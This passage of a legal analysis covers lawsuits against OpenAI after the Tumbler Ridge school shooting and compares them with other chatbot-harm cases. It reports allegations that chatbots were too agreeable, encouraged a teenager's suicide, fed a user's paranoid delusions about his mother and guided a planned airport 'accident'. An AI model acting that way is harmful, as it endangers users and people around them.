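McIntyre reported a total of 41 suits but did not break it down. Press reports describe only 39: the seven from April, the thirty that people at the school filed on September 2, British Columbia's of September 21, and one by the local school district. Global News had counted 37 claims in early September, so the two unexplained suits probably came between then and mid-November. More survivors or relatives are the most likely plaintiffs, because McIntyre mentions no other kind, but the province or the district could also have filed more than one suit.

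The total may keep rising. More than 100 people were evacuated from the school, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits against OpenAI unfold alongside new details* (2026), and most of them have not sued. They generally have until at least February 2028 to sue.

### The failed mediation

Before the September suits, OpenAI took part in a mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties seek a settlement but cannot impose one. On September 3, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the thirty new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from the mediation. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful and urged Altman "to be good to his word", according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

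OpenAI did not immediately respond. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had written that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", but in the fuller statement that Bond quoted, he was referring to the litigation. He did not say whether OpenAI had left the mediation.

Eby is not a neutral witness, since his government had hired lawyers in July and sued OpenAI less than three weeks after he spoke. In the published report, he did not say who had taken part, what anyone had offered or why the talks ended. The timing gives his account some support, because the thirty suits and OpenAI's first request to move the cases to Canada came on the same day, as they might if talks had just collapsed. However, a court deadline could also explain OpenAI's filing. The failed mediation may explain why the plaintiffs filed in September, but they were already likely to sue unless OpenAI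 settled, because Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, had been planning about two dozen more suits since April.

The court may never find out who was to blame for the failed mediation, because California law keeps most of what people say in mediation out of evidence, and the reason the talks failed is irrelevant to what OpenAI should have done in June 2025. A judge generally has to approve a settlement of a child's claim, so even a successful mediation would not have ended the matter privately.

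### Pupils and staff without gunshot wounds

The thirty plaintiffs in the September suits are pupils, teachers and a principal. The shooter wounded two pupils who survived, according to The New York Times (2026). One of them, Maya Gebala, had already sued in April, so at most one of the September plaintiffs has a gunshot wound. The rest are suing mainly over what they saw, heard and feared.

CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) describes several of them. Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, had sent pupils to the library with her educational assistant, not knowing that most of the shootings would happen there. A Grade 10 pupil hid in a storage closet with classmates and watched his teacher try for 45 minutes to revive a victim. Another teacher was in a classroom with her nephew. Two siblings were separated, and each feared the other was dead.

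The April families do not have to prove this kind of injury separately, because their claims are based on a death or, in Maya's case, on gunshot wounds. People without physical injuries have to satisfy extra rules, which courts created partly because one violent event can frighten many people.

In California, the September plaintiffs' more promising route is to show that they were in danger themselves. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), people sued over their fear of cancer after a tyre company's waste contaminated their well water. The California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid causing others distress. But it allowed a plaintiff with no physical injury to recover for serious distress if the defendant broke some other duty to them and the breach threatened them with physical harm.

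If OpenAI had a duty to call the police to protect the people at the school, it would be hard to argue that the duty covered the pupils in the library but not the one in the closet. A win for the April families on the question of duty would therefore help most of the September plaintiffs. Each would still have to prove where they were, how close the danger came and how badly it affected them. Their distress must be more than a reasonable person could cope with, which someone who hid from the shooter should be able to show without much difficulty. A member of staff who was at home that day would have a much weaker claim.

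A plaintiff can instead claim as a bystander to someone else's injury. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a mother hurried to the scene after a car hit her son and found him bloody and unconscious. She lost because she had not been there when it happened. The California Supreme Court held that a bystander must be closely related to the victim, be present and aware that the victim is being hurt, and suffer serious distress as a result.

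Few of the September plaintiffs seem to fit that description. Siblings are close enough relatives, but if both escaped unhurt, neither witnessed an injury to the other. An aunt usually doesn't count unless she lives with the child. A teacher doesn't count as a pupil's relative, so Rushlow can't recover as a bystander for her grief over her pupils and her assistant. She can rely on the danger to herself, because she says she and her colleagues shielded children with their bodies during the gunfire. A jury that accepted this would struggle to separate her fear from her grief.

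Unlike most of the April families, all thirty September plaintiffs can seek punitive damages without relying on a dead child's estate, and their lawyers say they are seeking them. The amounts would still depend partly on the ordinary damages for each plaintiff's distress.

They would also lose less than the bereaved parents if the cases moved to British Columbia, because Canadian law compensates serious mental injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017) that a plaintiff does not need a diagnosis of a recognised psychiatric illness. Workers' compensation may complicate teachers' claims wherever the cases are heard. If a worker in British Columbia accepts benefits for an injury that an outsider caused, the compensation board can generally take over the worker's claim against that outsider.

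In other respects the September suits resemble the April ones, although they blame OpenAI's public-relations leadership more directly for the silence. They also describe the June 2025 flag in slightly stronger terms. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes the category as "gun violence activity and attack planning", whereas the M.G. complaint, as quoted by Bond, has "planning" without the word "attack". OpenAI's records should show which wording is correct.

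There are also two versions of Kwon's reply to these suits. In the Canadian Press report carried by CFJC Today, OpenAI's staff use "hard-to-define standards and processes" for police referrals. In Bond's version, they "work hard to define standards and processes". Bond's version makes more sense, and the other looks like a transcription error, though plaintiffs who think OpenAI's threshold was too vague might be tempted to use it.

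### The province and the school district

British Columbia is suing to recover what the shooting cost the government. When it hired lawyers in July, the B.C. government (2026) compared the case to its earlier litigation against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. Weichel reported that officials have said any proceeds would support the town, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting happened. Demolition of the old school began in the summer, and pupils are using portable classrooms.

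*British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's analysis published before the province filed, suggests that the province focused on its own costs partly because provincial law gives bereaved families so little. A simpler explanation is that the families can sue for themselves, and a government can't normally collect damages for its citizens' grief.

The province can sue in federal court because section 1332(a)(4) of title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a foreign state sue American citizens there, and the definition of a foreign state includes its political subdivisions. The province alleges that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but like the families, it will have to prove that a call probably would have prevented it.

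Unlike the families, the province also has to show that the law allows a government to recover this kind of loss. American courts usually expect taxpayers to pay for public services, even when somebody's carelessness made them necessary. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), the city sued a railway for its emergency costs after tank cars of gas derailed. The Ninth Circuit, applying Arizona law, ruled against the city because no statute entitled it to recover those costs. A California appeal court ruled similarly in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), in which a county sought policing costs from protesters at a nuclear plant.

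Those decisions are a serious problem for any claim for the cost of police time, counselling or emergency care. The comparison with tobacco and opioids is of limited help, because British Columbia's lawsuits against those industries relied on a special statute for each, and the province has none for AI companies. In 2024 the government introduced a broader bill that could have covered social media firms, but paused it within two months, after several of those firms agreed to work with the government on online safety.

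British Columbia may be able to use an older statute, the Health Care Costs Recovery Act, which lets the province recover what it spends on treating people injured by a wrongdoer. To use it in San Francisco, the province would probably have to persuade the judge to apply Canadian law to those costs, while the families want California law to govern their damages. A judge could grant both requests, but making them would be awkward for the province and the families as allies.

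The province's claim for the new school is probably its best morally, but it is legally unusual. The Flagstaff court recognised that governments can sometimes recover the cost of protecting their own property, but the authorities here are demolishing a building they could presumably have repaired, because they do not want children to go back into it. OpenAI can call that a policy choice. The province can answer that the choice was predictable, since Newtown, Connecticut, also demolished and replaced Sandy Hook Elementary School after the 2012 shooting there.

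OpenAI may also argue that the province's loss is purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove people from their homes near Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. Physical damage to the school would help distinguish the province's case, but it might not justify recovering the full cost of a new building.

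Suing has also made the province's own conduct easier to attack. Unlike the pupils, the province was responsible for some of the policing, mental-health care and gun rules that OpenAI cites, and a jury could reduce its damages accordingly. A foreign government that sues in an American court also gives up its immunity from counterclaims over the same events. The province's suit wouldn't expose the RCMP, a federal force, to counterclaims, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has filed one.

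Much less is public about the school district's suit. McIntyre lists the district among the plaintiffs but gives no filing date or amount. School boards in British Columbia generally own their buildings, so the district may have the better claim to have suffered the damage. But the province generally pays for major construction, so it may have the better claim to have paid for the damage. They cannot both collect the full cost of the same school. The district could also have its own losses, such as the cost of substitute teachers and extra counselling.

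Courts in California have disagreed about similar claims by American school districts, which sued social media companies for the cost of dealing with pupils' mental-health problems. In June 2024 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, rejected one group of claims because the districts' losses resulted from harm to their pupils. That October the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let other districts continue with much of their negligence case. Tumbler Ridge's district has a more direct connection to the harm than either group, because the attack took place inside one of its schools.

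### The cases before Judge Corley

OpenAI first asked to move the cases to Canada on September 2, and had filed dozens of motions by September 18, according to Weichel. On November 18, OpenAI and Altman also asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on legal grounds.

| Matter | Position in early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Jacqueline Scott Corley, federal court in San Francisco | |
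| Handling | The defendants attack all 41 suits together; no reported order merging them into one case | November 18 |
| Motion to move the cases to Canada | Pending | Filed September 2; individual plaintiffs replied November 5 |
| Motion to dismiss on duty and free speech | Pending | Filed November 18 |
| Request to keep the chat logs sealed | Mostly refused, except for conversations about weapons and explosives | Ruling on December 3; release set for December 8 |
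| Next hearing | No date reported | |

Arguing the motions together does not merge the suits. A judge can handle related cases side by side and decide their common questions once, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. That would be sensible here because whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police is largely the same question in every suit, but a frightened pupil's damages and the price of a school require different evidence.

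If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, the plaintiffs can appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If she keeps them, OpenAI generally can't appeal that decision immediately, and she will turn to the November motion. She may also rule differently on different plaintiffs' claims, because the province's claim for its costs could fail even if every pupil's claim survives.

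## How do these cases fit among other suits over chatbot harm?

Before filing the April suits, Jay Edelson's firm had brought four other cases that blame a chatbot for a death or for stalking, three against OpenAI and one against Google. The firm first sued over harm to chatbot users, then over harm to people those users knew, and now over harm to strangers. Other law firms and the state of Florida are making similar claims.

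### Jay Edelson's firm

Edelson PC (2026) describes these cases on a web page that invites people with similar claims to get in touch. The firm works on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless they win, and a family from a small mining town can sue one of the world's most valuable companies. If the clients win, the lawyers take a share, often about a third in American injury cases.

Contingency fees also give the firm a reason to aim for very large damages. A third of the billion dollars Edelson has mentioned would be about $333 million. An order making OpenAI report dangerous users would earn the firm no contingency fee, although California judges can sometimes make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees when a case benefits the public.

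The firm says it filed the first lawsuit "in every major category of AI harm". It has a commercial interest in saying so, because a reputation for being first attracts clients and can help a firm win a leading role when a judge groups many cases together. Some of the firsts are narrower than they sound. At one point the page credits the firm with the first wrongful-death case against an AI company, but the mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had sued in October 2024, ten months before Edelson's first such case. Elsewhere the page more accurately describes the firm's case as the first against OpenAI. Being the first to bring a kind of claim also means that no court has upheld one at the time of filing.

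The page also mentions that the firm helped win a $1.5 billion settlement from the AI company Anthropic over copyrighted books. That shows an AI company will pay a great deal to end a lawsuit. But American copyright law allows damages within a fixed range per work, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that a chatbot had influenced anybody's behaviour.

### From the user to strangers

The table compares the firm's five sets of cases. The third column gives the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has tested.

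| Case | Who was harmed | What the company allegedly knew | Main theory | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, a user who died by suicide | Its software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm | Defective design | Grouped with other state cases in San Francisco; no reported trial date |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams, December 2025 | Adams, 83, whose son used ChatGPT, killed her and then himself | ChatGPT was too agreeable; no reported human review of his account | Defective design | In the same group of state cases |
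| *Gavalas v. Google*, March 2026 | Jonathan Gavalas, 36, a user who died by suicide | No reported human review of his account | Defective design | Federal court in northern California; no reported ruling |
| *Doe v. OpenAI*, April 2026 | A user's former girlfriend, whom he stalked and threatened | It had closed his account and restored it, and she later reported him | Negligent entrustment | Judge kept his account locked until a hearing on May 6; no reported later ruling |
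| The April suits | Pupils and a member of staff at the school | Reviewers thought the shooter was a credible threat | Negligence over the missing referral; defective design | Motions to dismiss pending |

The Raine case has the simplest argument about duty, because Adam Raine used ChatGPT himself and a manufacturer owes its users reasonable care. His parents allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions for suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, a site that recruits clients, repeats that count and adds that ChatGPT never ended the conversations or alerted the authorities.

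Causation is harder to prove, even for a user's own family. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link to earlier carelessness, unless the carelessness left the person unable to control the impulse. Another obstacle is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the state Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to send a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to those counsellors, though the Raines say the chatbot encouraged their son, which is worse than failing to refer him.

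OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In the Gavalas case, a Google spokesperson similarly said that its chatbot, Gemini, had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. These responses help the companies only up to a point, because a jury will also want to know what the chatbot wrote between referrals.

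Suzanne Adams was not the user, so her estate has to prove more. Her death depended on her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, believing what ChatGPT told him and then deciding to kill her. But ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him, which makes it easier to connect the replies with her.

Soelberg's estate, represented by Hagens Berman, filed a separate federal suit about three weeks after Edelson filed for Adams. When Judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue on April 13, 2026, he wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams' death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide, The Answer San Diego reported. A jury could find, for instance, that ChatGPT made Soelberg fear his mother but that he killed himself out of remorse. By the same reasoning, evidence that ChatGPT worsened the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mental state would not by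 itself prove that it led her to attack other people.

The Gavalas case came after the Adams case but again concerns harm to the user. According to O'Brien (2026), the suit also alleges that Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, which could have harmed strangers. No accident happened, and the people at the airport have no claim because negligence law doesn't compensate near misses.

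Nothing public shows that ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter anything about the pupils she killed, so their families cannot connect its replies to the victims as the Adams estate can. They have to show that the replies contributed to the shooter's violence in general, or that a call to the police would have stopped it. A duty to the pupils could also cover almost anyone a user might meet, whereas a duty to Adams could be limited to people whom a user's delusions are about.

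The Tumbler Ridge families partly make up for this with stronger allegations about what OpenAI knew. The Raines rely on automated flags, and no public account suggests that a human reviewer looked at Soelberg's chats before the killing. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, trained staff allegedly read the messages, thought people were in danger and asked to call the police.

### The account that OpenAI restored

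Jane Doe's case is the closest parallel because it also concerns what OpenAI's staff did after an account was flagged. The user in her case was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had become convinced he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. According to the complaint that Edelson PC filed for Doe, OpenAI emailed him on August 28, 2025 to say it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no more. The next day it told him it had closed the account by mistake, apologised and let him back in.

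Over the following days he sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that ChatGPT had written about Doe, with her full name in the title. He also wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. Doe alleges that OpenAI treated this as a login problem.

On November 13, Doe herself wrote to OpenAI. She named the man, called him her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. The man later threatened her, and in January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

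Doe's suit is a clearer case of negligent entrustment than Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI restored the account itself and so knew who was using it. Doe was also an identifiable victim, and she had told the company so. ChatGPT wrote the reports the man allegedly sent to her family and colleagues, so part of the harm came directly from its output. Because she lives in San Francisco, nobody can argue that her case belongs in another country.

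If a California court decides that OpenAI owed Doe no duty, the Tumbler Ridge families will struggle to persuade Judge Corley that it owed one to pupils it had never heard of. A win for Doe would help the families less than a loss would hurt them, because OpenAI could argue that it had Doe's name and her complaint. According to the firm's web page, reviewers found the shooter to be a "credible and specific" threat to real people. Evidence that the threat was specific would make the families' case more like Doe's, but the finding quoted in press accounts of the complaints includes only the word "credible".

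Doe's evidence has gaps too. She did not have the man's chat logs when she sued, and her lawyers relied mainly on material he had sent her. They first say that the account OpenAI reviewed in August contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But their source is a screenshot from about September 25, which they later use to show what he was doing after he got the account back, so the reviewer may never have seen those chats. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds, because the man believed sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives babies of oxygen and had written papers about it with ChatGPT.

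The software may therefore have mistaken an odd medical theory for something about weapons, and the reviewer may have sensibly corrected it. If so, OpenAI would have a good answer about August but a much weaker one about November, when a named victim asked for help.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by April 17. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's report the previous November, unless "the situation" meant the man's expected release from custody. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed to block the account but rejected Doe's other requests, such as telling her if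 the man tried to return.

Kahn's order shows that a judge will act quickly when a living person is in danger and the company barely objects to the main request. It reveals little about how a court would rule on liability, because a temporary order keeps the situation as it is until the judge can hear full arguments. The logs may matter more, because Edelson's lawyers could learn from them how OpenAI's software classified a dangerous user's messages two months after it flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter. However, a court may restrict the use of the logs in other cases.

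### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University also concern strangers. The widow of a man killed there brought a federal case in Florida. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

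The two sides in the widow's case have argued about duty and free speech, as in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. The press has not reported a ruling.

The main difference from Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI's staff are not publicly known to have reviewed the Florida gunman's chats before the attack. If the judge dismisses the widow's case because the company did not know enough, the Tumbler Ridge families can argue that they have the evidence she lacked, and if the judge lets it continue, they can argue that their case is stronger. The free-speech argument is more dangerous for them because it doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI knew. A ruling that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies to the Florida gunman would apply almost as well to its replies in Tumbler Ridge, though Judge Corley would not have to follow it.

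If the widow wins on the question of duty, that ruling might also be hard to use in California. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally has a duty to reduce the risk or protect others from it. In that case, a worker's machine struck a buried electric cable in an area that the power company had marked as safe. The Florida rule starts from the risk that the defendant created, so it suits a claim about ChatGPT's replies. California also recognises a duty when a defendant creates a danger, but its courts usually look for a special relationship when the claim is that the defendant failed to protect strangers from someone else.

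Florida's government has gone further than the victims. WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges before filing a civil suit on June 1. No charge against the company is public. To convict OpenAI of helping the gunman commit murder, prosecutors would generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it intended the crime. The Tumbler Ridge aiding-and-abetting count faces the same difficulty, but with a lower standard of proof. Florida prosecutors could instead pursue offences based on extreme carelessness, but they would still need to tie it to people at the company.

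The investigation could help the Tumbler Ridge families even if it leads to no charges. Prosecutors can demand documents without first defeating a motion to dismiss, and some of what they obtain may become public. Records of how OpenAI handled the Florida account in spring 2025 would show what its investigators had recently learned about campus violence when they reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account that June.

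In September Uthmeier also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). This goes well beyond what the Tumbler Ridge families want. It also fits the shooting poorly, because the gunman used an existing model, and stopping work on future models would not make current ones safer. But a judge considering such a request normally has to assess how likely the state is to win, so even a refusal could include an early opinion on the evidence.

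### What have other courts decided so far?

No court has decided, in a reported ruling, whether a chatbot company owes a duty to the people its users attack. Judges have mostly decided which claims can continue and in which court.

The most useful early ruling for the families is still *Garcia*, in which Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims over a teenager's suicide go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct, while the surviving claims included some for negligence. The Tumbler Ridge cases may well divide the same way, with negligence claims lasting longer than those for aiding and abetting.

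In January 2026, about eight months after that ruling and ten months before the planned trial, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement suggests that companies become more willing to pay once a judge has let such a case continue. OpenAI could also decide to settle if Corley denies its motions, though it faces 41 suits over one event and a government that wants a new school.

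A defamation case has tested liability for a chatbot's words more directly. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false accusations by its earlier chatbot, Bard. The ruling weakens the argument that nobody is liable for what a chatbot writes. But courts have long allowed people to sue over damaging falsehoods about them, and ChatGPT's alleged replies to the shooter were harmful for other reasons.

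The largest group of cases is in San Francisco's state court. Early in 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated about a dozen suits against OpenAI, including those over Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams, despite an objection from one plaintiffs' lawyer (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, who can settle shared legal questions and organise the exchange of evidence once for all of them. This can save years of repeated work but slows down the plaintiffs who are ready first. Murphy paused all of these cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

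On August 4, that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, with four co-leads and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they could not cooperate (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The court was still organising the lawyers a year after the Raines sued, which is another reason to doubt that the Tumbler Ridge cases will reach a jury in 2027, although they are before a different judge and do not have to wait for the state cases.

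In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same state court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Most of these cases are about harm to users, so they could produce evidence on how OpenAI designed GPT-4o without addressing what the company owes to people who don't use its products. The Adams estate's case is the exception, because Adams was not a user. If Schulman has to decide what OpenAI owed Adams, Corley will have a California judge's view of California law on a question close to her own.

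## What reporting rules do the families want, and what would they cost?

Besides damages, the families want an injunction, a court order that OpenAI would have to obey or face penalties for contempt. In the April suits, they ask the court to order OpenAI to refer dangerous users to the police, keep out people it has removed for violence, and make ChatGPT less agreeable in high-risk conversations. OpenAI has since voluntarily moved some way towards all three, but it could reverse those changes.

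### What would the order say?

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. If Judge Corley ordered OpenAI to refer dangerous users to the police, the order would have to define a dangerous user, set a deadline and specify which police force should get the report.

The hard part of writing a reporting rule is defining which threats it covers. One version would require OpenAI to report a user whenever its reviewers conclude that the user poses a credible threat of serious violence to real people, even if no attack seems imminent. If the plaintiffs are right about what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, that rule would have required OpenAI to report the shooter's first account to the police. A rule copied from California's statute on therapists might not have required a report, because that statute covers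 only threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

Either rule would let OpenAI decide how thoroughly to search chats. Corley could instead order OpenAI to scan them to a set standard, but this might damage later prosecutions. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let prosecutors use evidence of child exploitation that came from searches by Yahoo and Facebook, because the companies had searched for their own reasons and were not acting for the government. If a judge had ordered the search, a defendant could argue that it needed a warrant. Congress avoided much of this problem by requiring companies to report the child abuse material they find, but not to search for it.

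OpenAI can also argue that its new policies make an order unnecessary. The families' best reply is *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that a man could continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would never put him back. But the families would first have to show that they themselves are at risk of further harm.

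### What has OpenAI changed?

| What the families want | What OpenAI does or has promised | What an order could add |
|---|---|---|
| Refer dangerous users to the police | Reports an "imminent and credible" risk, even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or date | A legal duty, and perhaps a lower threshold |
| Keep removed users out | May close their other accounts and try to block new ones | A measure of how many get back in |
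| Put public safety ahead of agreeable replies | Will end some chats in which a user fixates on violence | Outside testing |

In the February letter to Canadian AI minister Evan Solomon, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police. That could save time, because a tip from OpenAI might otherwise go through the FBI first. She also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence. This second promise has had less attention than the referral criteria but may matter as much, since reviewers can't assess a chat that the software never sends them.

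The threshold still includes the word "imminent", but it now seems to matter less. If a user does not have to mention a date, reviewers must judge urgency from other things, such as the user's state of mind or access to weapons, and careful reviewers could easily disagree. In its April post, OpenAI mentioned "structured criteria" for these cases but did not list them. It also described the danger as "harm to others", where its spokeswoman had earlier said "serious physical harm to others". OpenAI may have loosened the threshold or just shortened the wording.

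In March, Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI apply the new approach to old cases too, by reviewing every message it had flagged in the past year and considering whether the RCMP should see it, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The request was sensible because O'Leary had said that OpenAI would now refer the shooter's first account, so other accounts closed under the old criteria might qualify too. OpenAI has announced no result.

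On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals concerned, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. As a rough comparison, the *Wall Street Journal*'s earlier figure was 15 to 30 a year, and at that rate 200 referrals would have taken more than six years. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases, and ChatGPT has gained users, but neither seems likely to explain such a large increase.

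This helps the families in one respect, because OpenAI can no longer easily say that reporting many more people is impractical. The company also reports far more users for child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months, so OpenAI now appears to contact the police about violence much more often than it receives such requests.

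The changes in the October post also bring ChatGPT closer to the design the families want. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end the chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, whatever their age or reason, presumably including crime historians.

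Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Such an alert might have reached the shooter's mother, but OpenAI introduced parental controls only in autumn 2025, after it had closed the shooter's first account. The controls also work only if the family has set them up.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include referrals by country, account bans or the error rate of its age-prediction software. The announced contents also don't include how many banned users return, the figure the families would most need for their second demand.

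### What happened after two referrals

In one case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a *USA Today* story. Officers found the woman, who had kept his threatening messages to her. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and got eight years' probation with no prison term.

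The referral may well have saved her life. But the man had identified a victim and given a deadline, so his messages would probably also have met the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025. The case shows that a report can work when police know whom to protect, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle vaguer threats.

The other case is less clear. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. They then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that investigators got only his side of the chats, Rijo reported.

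The Florida officers also received only the user's messages. Leaving out ChatGPT's replies does little to protect anyone's privacy, and it makes the messages harder to interpret. "I'd do it at night" reads differently if the chatbot has just asked how a character in a novel would commit a murder. The replies could also show whether ChatGPT had encouraged the user, which gives OpenAI a reason to leave them out. An order requiring referrals should probably require OpenAI to send the whole conversation.

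### What do other AI companies do?

The AI consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks and has not published a threshold for doing so. One of the users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Most companies would report such a threat, so that case is a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a threat against strangers.

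Google and Meta say in their general policies that they may give the authorities a user's information to prevent death or serious physical harm, which leaves them free not to. An injunction against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and a user it removed could move to a competitor the same day. Only legislation could set one rule for all the companies.

### Would a new law require reports?

Soon after the attack, Canada's government threatened to legislate. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if OpenAI's changes were not "forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported. On June 10, 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it.

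The bill would make chatbot operators reduce the risk that their products encourage acts that could cause death or serious injury. The maximum fine would be 5 per cent of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), an overview by the law firm Torys. Even if Parliament passes the bill, the government must still set up the commission and write regulations, so the law would not take full effect quickly.

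The bill seems milder on police reports than the ministers' language in February. Operators would have to describe "any protocols" they have for telling the police about serious risks and disclose how often they use them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A company could presumably comply by saying it had no such protocol. But section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada is headed "Duty to implement emergency measures — crisis intervention". If those measures, or later regulations, include calling the police, the bill could require referrals.

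Critics expect Bill C-34 to increase reporting in any case. One is Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group campaigning against the bill. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Neilson argues that companies facing unclear duties and large penalties will monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. Neilson puts the maximum penalty at 3 per cent of revenue, though the bill may have separate limits for offences and for administrative penalties. The prediction of more reporting is plausible, since the risk of being sued could have the same effect.

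The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposed using an online-harms law to make companies report private chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University warns that compulsory monitoring would raise problems under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It wants regulators to focus on how companies design chatbots.

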